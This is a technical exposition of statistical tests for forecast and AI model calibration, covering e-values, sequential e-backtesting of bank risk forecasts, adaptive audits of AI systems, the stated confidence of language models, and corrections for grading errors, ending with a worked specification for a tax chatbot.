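A correction for repeated looks requires the auditor to plan the number of looks in advance. E-values remove that requirement. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so a large value is evidence against the null. It can be interpreted as the money a gambler holds after starting with 1 and betting against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds.

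Suppose a model gives an answer probability p of being right, and the gambler thinks the true probability is q. The bet multiplies the gambler's capital by q/p if the answer is right and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is wrong. If the model is calibrated, the expected multiplier is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the gambler cannot expect to gain, whatever q is. The gambler may choose a new q before each answer, using all the earlier results.

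Write M_t for the capital after t answers. This sequence is an e-process, which means that its expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. Let τ be the stopping time and α the intended size of the test. Because M is never negative,

1 ≥ E(M_τ) ≥ (1/α) × P(M_τ ≥ 1/α),

and therefore P(M_τ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α. One possible rule is to stop as soon as the capital reaches 1/α, so the chance that it ever does so is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. An auditor who rejects calibration when the capital reaches 20 can check after every answer, for as long as they like, and will still reject a calibrated model at most 5% of the time.

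Suppose a model always outputs 0.9 and the auditor bets that 80% of its answers are right. Each right answer multiplies the capital by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, and each wrong one by 0.2/0.1 = 2. If seven of the first 20 answers are wrong, the capital is 2^7 × 0.89^13 ≈ 28, and the auditor can already reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. The table gives the capital after 100 answers.

| Right answers out of 100 | Capital |
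|---|---|
| 90 | 0.03 |
| 84 | 3.3 |
| 82 | 17 |
| 81 | 38 |
| 80 | 85 |

The one-sided binomial test rejected calibration at 84 right answers, but here the auditor needs 81 or fewer at that point to reject it. With 84 right answers, the auditor's capital would have been only 5.6 even with the best fixed bet, q = 0.84, which the auditor could know only in hindsight.

A test that lets the auditor look at any time needs more answers to reach the same power. If the model is right 80% of the time, the auditor has an 80% chance of rejecting within about 105 answers, compared with 69 for a one-sided test with a fixed sample. But the auditor can stop early when the evidence is strong, and needs only about 73 answers on average. An auditor who has not yet rejected can continue.

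Some of the loss comes from the threshold. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that the true chance of crossing 1/α is often well below α, and looks for lower thresholds that keep the guarantee. In this example, a calibrated model would reach 20 at some point about 4% of the time, already close to the allowed 5%, so a lower threshold would recover little.

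The choice of q matters more. If the model is right 87% of the time, an auditor who bets on 0.8 tends to lose money even though the model is overconfident. An auditor who bets on 0.85 slowly gains. The auditor can avoid fixing q in advance by estimating it from earlier answers.

Near-duplicate questions remain a problem with betting. The null hypothesis here is that each answer has a 90% chance of being right given all the earlier results. If the model has just failed nine versions of a question, it will probably fail the tenth too, so the capital may reach 20 even though the model is calibrated over the whole population.

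E-values are easy to combine. An auditor who gets an e-value of 8 from one sample may decide to collect another, and if the second gives 4, the product is 32, which exceeds the rejection threshold of 20. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they are dependent, so an auditor can test ten subgroups at once by averaging their e-values. If the model fails in only one subgroup and the other nine e-values are close to zero, the failing subgroup needs an e-value of 200 to bring the average to 20. The Bonferroni correction would also require 200.

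### An e-value version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Henzi and colleagues used e-values to build a test of exact calibration that needs no bins. The auditor fits a non-decreasing calibration curve to a random half of the cases, then bets on the other half, using the curve's value at each output as q. The final e-value is the average over many random splits, so a single lucky split has little effect on the result.

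An ideal version of the test averages over every possible order of the cases and updates the curve after each case. Henzi and colleagues prove that its e-value eventually grows without limit for practically any miscalibrated model, even one whose true curve goes up and down. But the growth can be extremely slow. For the model with ten billion stripes, the best non-decreasing curve is almost the diagonal, so the e-value would barely grow. The ideal version also can't be computed for realistic samples, because there are far too many possible orders.

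In the simulations where the classical test kept close to its nominal 5%, the practical version of the e-value test rejected calibrated predictions at most 1% of the time. It also had less power than the classical test. Henzi and colleagues attribute the lower power to the split, which leaves only part of the data for betting, and to errors in the estimated curve. When they used the true probabilities for betting, the power was comparable to that of the classical test. The errors in the curve reduced power more than the split did.

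They do not consider the lower power a problem, because critics already call the classical test too powerful in large samples. This is a weak defence, because lower power does not replace a margin. The better argument for the test is that it does not require an analyst to choose bins, a choice that could determine the classical test's result on the adjusted credit card predictions.

### Forecasts checked as the results arrive

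Bank supervisors receive a new result every trading day, but the Basel rule counts exceptions over a year. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2024) propose a test in *E-backtesting* that the supervisor can check daily. The null hypothesis is that the bank's stated risk is at least as large as the true risk given everything known the day before, so the burden of proof stays with the supervisor.

For a 99% value at risk, let X be 100 on a day with an exception and 0 on any other day. If the chance of an exception is at most 1%, X has an expected value of at most 1. The supervisor chooses a fraction λ between 0 and 1 to stake each day, and the capital changes by the factor

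1 − λ + λX.

With λ = 1/99, an exception doubles the capital and a quiet day reduces it by about 1%, which amounts to betting that the true rate is 2%. After 250 days, the capital is 11 with seven exceptions and 22 with eight. A supervisor who rejects at 20 therefore needs more exceptions over a full year than the five that start the Basel committee's yellow zone. The test can also reject within weeks, since five exceptions in the first 51 days are enough.

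A fixed stake works badly if exceptions become frequent after a long period with few or none. After three years without an exception, the capital would be about 0.0005, and the supervisor would need very strong evidence to raise it to 20. A rule that sets λ from past losses, as Wang and colleagues propose, can keep the stakes close to zero while exceptions are rare.

The method doesn't assume that losses are independent or follow a particular distribution, and it also works for expected shortfall. Wang and colleagues suggest using several thresholds to create zones like those of the Basel rule. A capital of 5 or 10 could serve as an early warning, which a bank with prudent forecasts would have at most a 20% or 10% chance of triggering, respectively.

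Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, tested monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models were mostly calibrated. The more elaborate Bayesian vector autoregressions tended to be overconfident, and were clearly miscalibrated during the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel out forecasts that are too high in another.

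Long-range forecasts are harder to test this way. With a horizon of 12 months, the outcome of January's forecast is still unknown when the forecaster issues February's. Grob and colleagues therefore describe 12 sequences of bets, one for each calendar month, and average the highest capital that each has reached. To keep the 5% guarantee at every check, this average has to reach about 135 (20 × e × ln 12, where e is Euler's number) instead of 20.

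### What the auditor can see

An auditor of a deployed model often tests many subgroups repeatedly, to find out as soon as the model fails for any of them. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for forecasts of a quantile, such as the level that a shop's sales should stay at or below on 70% of days. It defines calibration relative to the information the auditor has.

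Suppose a third of all days have a promotion, and sales stay at or below the forecast level on 50% of promotion days and 80% of other days. The overall share is then exactly 70%. An auditor can win bets against this forecaster by betting one way on promotion days and the other way on the rest, but only if the auditor knows when the promotions take place or can guess it from earlier results.

Both auditors use a valid test, but they test different null hypotheses. The auditor with the calendar tests a stricter null, which requires 70% on each kind of day. A rejection by the less informed auditor is also evidence against the stricter null, but a pass doesn't show whether the stricter null is true.

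Antonov and colleagues ran both kinds of audit on Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, with sales data from the retail chain Rossmann. Audits that used only the overall record rarely rejected forecasts of the middle quantiles. Audits that also used information about promotions and Saturdays found clear miscalibration, and the bets that made money showed which of these features was responsible.

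### The model's null and the auditor's null

People who test generative AI systems often also choose each new test case based on the previous results. They may look at only 10 to 50 cases, concentrate on the ones they expect the system to get wrong, and stop when they have seen enough. The cases are not a random sample, so the results cannot show how well the system performs on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) works out what such an audit can show, using two opposed null hypotheses.

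- The model's null states that no bad subgroup exists: in every subgroup above a minimum size, the system's average score is at least a required level.
- The auditor's null states that the auditor's search will find a bad subgroup: from some step within a budget of m cases onwards, every subgroup the auditor samples from has an average score below that level.

The auditor bets against both null hypotheses. Suppose the required level is 80% right answers. The auditor might bet on 50% against the model's null, so that a wrong answer multiplies the capital by 2.5 and a right one by 0.625. Four wrong answers in a row would then reject that null, and the system would fail the audit. The auditor might bet on 95% against the auditor's null, starting only when the budget is used up. Eighteen right answers in a row would then reject this null, and the system would pass.

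Zhou and colleagues prove that the wait is unavoidable. Before step m, no valid test of the auditor's null can have more power than its size, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed at the last step. A larger budget therefore makes the audit stricter.

The two tests can share the 5% level without a Bonferroni correction, because the two nulls cannot both be true. If no bad subgroup exists, no search can find one. But both can be false:

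| Situation | Model's null | Auditor's null | Verdict with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad subgroup exists | true | false | pass |
| One exists and the search finds it | false | true | fail |
| One exists and the search misses it | false | false | usually pass |

The last row shows why a weak auditor's pass certifies little. The statistics are correct, since the auditor's search found no bad subgroup, but the system is still bad for some users. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact complements as the budget grows if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that it always ends up sampling from bad subgroups when any exist. Sampling at random and training a model to predict where the system fails can meet this condition. The theorem does not give the budget needed for a particular system.

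As with the reversed null, the provider needs the auditor's null to be rejected to get a pass. But the auditor's null is a claim about the auditor's skill, not the model's error, so rejecting it does not limit how large that error can be, as rejecting the reversed null does. It is also easier to reject when the auditor is less competent, so a provider who chooses the auditor has a reason to choose a weak one.

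Zhou and colleagues' experiments show the same weakness. The researchers simulated an AI system that answers science questions and made it worse at chemistry, especially at advanced levels. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often missed the problem and passed the system. Adaptive auditors, which retrained a predictor of the system's accuracy after every case, found the problem more often. An auditor who knew the bad subgroup from the start could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no bad subgroup, the adaptive auditors took longer to pass it because they kept testing it where it performed worst.

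A second experiment tested a language model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The required level was 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, yet it learned to sample mostly from those with low agreement. The most powerful version of the test usually needed fewer cases than the fixed plans to show that the system fails.

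This work tests performance scores, such as whether an answer is right, rather than calibration. For a model that always outputs 0.9, the two tests are nearly the same, because requiring at least 85% right answers in every subgroup limits overconfidence to five points in each. When a model's outputs vary, a subgroup with low accuracy may still be well calibrated, because the model may have given those answers low probabilities. To test calibration, an auditor would have to bet against each answer's stated probability minus the margin, instead of against one required level.

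## Testing the stated confidence of language models

A language model outputs text, so an evaluator has to choose how to get a probability from it. The usual way is to ask the model to answer a question and then state the probability that its answer is correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares this with using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and with sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they agree.

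Some providers also reveal the probability of each word or letter the model writes. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that these probabilities can be misleading, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give the letter C a high probability whether or not C is right.

Stated confidence depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, to give it as one of five verbal labels, and to choose between answering and passing. Rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a higher expected score than passing if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed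 on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The null hypothesis in a test of stated confidence therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt and scale.

### Scores without a null hypothesis

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished four-choice questions, three times each. They report Brier scores, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECEs with ten bins, but do not test a null hypothesis. GPT-5 Standard and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest ECEs, at 0.067 and 0.069, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, at 0.344.

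The highest figure is far too large to be due to chance, but the lowest two are hard to interpret. If a calibrated model spread 200 answers evenly over ten bins, its estimated ECE would average about 0.07. If its answers fell into only three bins, around 25%, 85% and 95%, the average would be about 0.03. An evaluator would have to simulate the null hypothesis with the model's own outputs to find out whether 0.069 is evidence of miscalibration. The reported standard deviation of 0.009 does not help, because it measures only how much the score varied between runs on the same 200 questions.

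The benchmark also replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, so that models cannot improve their scores by refusing hard questions. But these substitutes are calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so if its real answers were overconfident by ten points on average, the gap across all answers would be only about eight points.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six question sets and registered their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They report ECEs and overconfidence, again without a test of calibration. After they removed questions that at least one model had not answered in a usable form, the sets ranged from 86 to 2,503 questions, so the same score is stronger evidence in some sets than in others. On the smallest set, logic questions from the US law school admission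 test (LSAT), Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.01. It got 83 of 86 right with an average confidence of 98%, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 90% to 99%. On the largest set, GPT-o3 was underconfident by only 3.5 points, but that gap is more than four standard deviations from zero.

LifeEval, one of the six sets, avoids most of this problem. The model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables, so chance variation in outcomes doesn't affect the comparison. On average, the models stated 34% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

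Ghosh and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that their three sources of confidence have equal ECEs, not that the model is calibrated. They had predicted a ranking, found a difference of 0.007 between best and worst (95% interval −0.016 to 0.027), and called the prediction falsified. "Not supported" would be more accurate, since the data are still compatible with a difference of more than 0.02. On the 842 questions where all three sources were available, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between samples (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The ECE of stated confidence was low partly because stated confidence stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%.

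### A hundred conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, on the condition that its chance of resolving each one was at least 50%. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model solved 9 of the other 87, with computer-checked proofs.

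| Stated probability | Problems | Expected solutions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 22.1 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The mean stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103. If the model were calibrated and the problems independent, the expected number of solutions would be 53.7, with a standard deviation of at most √(87 × 0.617 × 0.383) ≈ 4.5. The actual number, nine, is about ten standard deviations lower. Khaitan and colleagues give the exact probability of nine or fewer as 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The measured ECE was 0.513, whereas a calibrated model would average about 0.08 on these five bands and about 0.13 with ten equally filled bins.

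The problems were not independent. Five of the nine solutions came from two families of linked conjectures, and the researchers list 13 groups of related problems in all. If the model always solved or missed each group as a whole, the standard deviation would rise to about 6.5, but the shortfall would still be nearly seven standard deviations.

Letting the model pick the problems itself does not make the test unfair either, because a calibrated model solves about 60% of the problems to which it gives 60%, even when it picks them because of that number. A more serious complication is that the study did not fix how much effort each problem would get, so the forecasts did not refer to a precisely defined event. Still, only an implausibly large difference in effort could explain a gap of 51 points.

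Overconfidence this large can be detected with few problems. If a model states a probability of 0.617 on seven independent problems and its true success rate is 0.103, an exact two-sided test at the 5% level has 84% power. Detecting overconfidence of five percentage points at the same stated probability would take about 750 problems for 80% power. With the study's 87 problems, the smallest error detectable with 80% power is about 14 percentage points.

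The study's other main finding, which suggests that the model can rank problems, is much less certain. A solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from 41% to 91% when the researchers allowed for the related groups. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing.

### Wrong grades

Few evaluations have computer-checked outcomes. Suppose a model is right on exactly 90% of the answers to which it gives 0.9, but the grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. The share marked right is then

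0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

Grading errors can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a grader mislabels 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, a true frequency of 0.90 at a stated 0.9 will look like 0.86, and a true frequency of 0.10 at a stated 0.1 will look like 0.14. The model therefore looks overconfident at high probabilities and underconfident at low ones. At a stated 0.9, a two-sided 5% test of exact calibration would reject this model about 23% of the time with 100 answers and 97% of the time with 1,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern when one language model grades another, with grading errors lowering high measured accuracies and raising low ones.

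Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, write the observed frequency as a + (b − a)c, where c is the true frequency, a is the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and b the chance that it accepts a right one. More data do not remove the bias, and a majority vote among graders need not remove it either. A vote is no help, for instance, if all the graders use the same wrong answer key. If a and b are known, the evaluator can recover c as

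(observed frequency − a)/(b − a),

which here gives (0.86 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.9. The correction makes the estimate noisier, so the evaluator needs about 65% more answers for the same precision. It also assumes that grading errors do not depend on the stated confidence once the truth is fixed, which may fail if hard questions are also hard to grade.

Error rates of 5% are realistic:

- *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found about 30% of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be invalid as one popular evaluation used them. Nearly all of these were grading problems.
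- Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatic grades by hand and found five errors. All five were right answers marked wrong, among about 50 from the grader for symbolic mathematics, so accuracy in that group was understated by about ten points.
- In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor examined 612 medical questions, mostly ones that leading models disagreed on or all models missed. It judged 125 to have a faulty or disputable answer key. Removing them raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points.

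Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions cut GPT-5.2's calibration error from 45 to 36 points on the text-only questions, and from 63 to 28 points on those with a changed question or answer. The reviewers partly relied on models' answers, so some corrected answers may be biased towards the ones models tend to give. Even so, a calibration error of 36 points is far more than the remaining grading errors are likely to explain.

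An auditor can also allow for an imperfect grader under the reversed null. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes as its null hypothesis that a model fails too often, and estimates an AI judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample. Suppose a model must be right at least 85% of the time, and the judge flags 95% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A model that is right exactly 85% of the time would have 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 18.5% of its answers flagged, so the auditor passes a model only if its flagged share is far enough below 18.5%. With 200 human labels alone, a model that is right 90% of the time passes about 65% of the time. Adding 2,000 judged answers raises this to about 81%. Even unlimited judged answers would raise it only to about 89%, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

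### Several answers to one question

Three runs of the same 200 questions give 600 answers, but the answers are not independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on the same programming problems. If the answers in ConfidenceBench were similarly correlated, the design effect would be between 2.2 and 2.9, and the 600 answers would be equivalent to between 207 and 275 independent ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, and repeated runs reduce only the second part.

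Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call a model capability-calibrated if its confidence on each question equals its chance of answering that question correctly, averaged over all the answers it might give. This is strong calibration, which is easier to test in language models than in medicine because a model can answer the same question many times. If a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on a question but only 60 of its 100 answers are right, a binomial test rejects capability calibration, even if 0.9 is right on average over all questions.

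The stronger claim makes sense only if the model's answers to the same question vary. Michael and colleagues intended to run most of their models with settings that always produce the same answer. With such settings, the chance of being right on any one question is either 0 or 1, so no confidence in between could be correct in this sense.

### Round numbers

Models tend to state their confidence in a few round values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models 3,136 questions and found that each used only 15 to 28 distinct values. Each model's three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often and was right on 85% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

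This habit makes testing easier because the evaluator can run a binomial test at each common value. About 53 answers with 95% stated confidence give 80% power to detect an error as large as GPT-5.2's. A ten-bin ECE loses this advantage because it puts 90%, 95% and 100% in the same bin, where their errors can cancel. Michael and colleagues gave 100% its own bin.

The exact null is useless at a stated confidence of 100%, because a single wrong answer refutes it. Suppose a model's stated confidence is its true chance of being right, rounded to the nearest five points. It then states 100% whenever that chance is above 97.5%, and if those chances are evenly spread, 1.25% of the answers are wrong. With only 100 such answers, the test would reject this model 72% of the time. A margin of two points would allow for the rounding.

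### Questions that models fail

Benchmark makers often look for questions that current models get wrong, and this can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of the questions they answer with 90% confidence, and the second fails half of the questions that the first fails. If the benchmark keeps only questions that the first model failed, the second will be right on 50% of them while still stating 90% confidence. A test will correctly reject calibration on that benchmark, but the result is weak evidence about calibration on the questions that users ask. Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions against leading models this way, so the calibration errors measured on it are likely to be larger than in ordinary use.

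The choice of questions can reverse the direction of the calibration error. In Michael and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was overconfident by 39 points on the LSAT questions and underconfident by 5 on SciQ, a set of science questions. In a mixture of 11% LSAT and 89% SciQ questions, its average confidence would match its accuracy. An evaluator therefore has to define the population of questions before choosing a sample size.

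### A worked specification

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers tax questions and states its confidence in each answer. Staff check an answer if its chance of being right is below 85%, and the company removes its warning note if the chance is above 95%. An evaluator wants to know whether the company can rely on a stated confidence of 90%.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Population | Random sample of last year's user questions, without near-duplicates |
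| Form of calibration | How often a single answer is right when the chatbot states 90%, with its normal prompt and settings |
| Null hypothesis | The true frequency is at most 85% or at least 95% |
| Margin | Five points, from the company's two decision thresholds |
| Size | 5% |
| Grading | By two tax experts, with known error rates of 1% in each direction |
| Sample | 600 questions answered with a stated 90%, one answer each |
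| Power | 97% if the true frequency is 90%, 87% if it is 89% |

The grading errors shift the limits slightly. A true frequency of 85% would appear as 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.85 = 84.3%, and one of 95% as 94.1%. The evaluator therefore runs the two one-sided binomial tests against these shifted limits. The opposite one-sided tests at the same limits show when the model is clearly outside the margin.

| Answers graded right, of 600 | What the evaluator can say about a stated 90% |
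|---|---|
| 490 or fewer | It is overconfident by more than five points |
| 491 to 520 | The data do not show whether the error is within five points; if there is one, it is probably overconfidence |
| 521 to 554 | It is right between 85% and 95% of the time |
| 555 to 574 | The data do not show whether the error is within five points; if there is one, it is probably underconfidence |
| 575 or more | It is underconfident by more than five points |

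Each definite statement comes from a test with an error rate of at most 5% and applies only to this population, prompt and model version. The chatbot does not pass in the second and fourth rows, but the evaluator should report those results as inconclusive.

The evaluator will have to ask more than 600 questions, because the chatbot will not state 90% every time. In Dai and Wang's study, LLaMA-4-Maverick stated 90 on 36% of questions, a rate that would require about 1,700 questions. Only the 600 answers at 90% need grading. The evaluator can stop asking once there are 600 of them, because that decision depends on the stated confidences and not on whether the answers are right.

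The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of grading errors. If the experts were wrong 3% of the time in each direction instead of 1%, a perfectly calibrated chatbot would pass only about 74% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time would pass about half the time instead of at most 5%. The evaluator should have some of the grades checked independently before relying on the 1% figure. If only a few grades are checked, the evaluator should also widen the allowance for chance.
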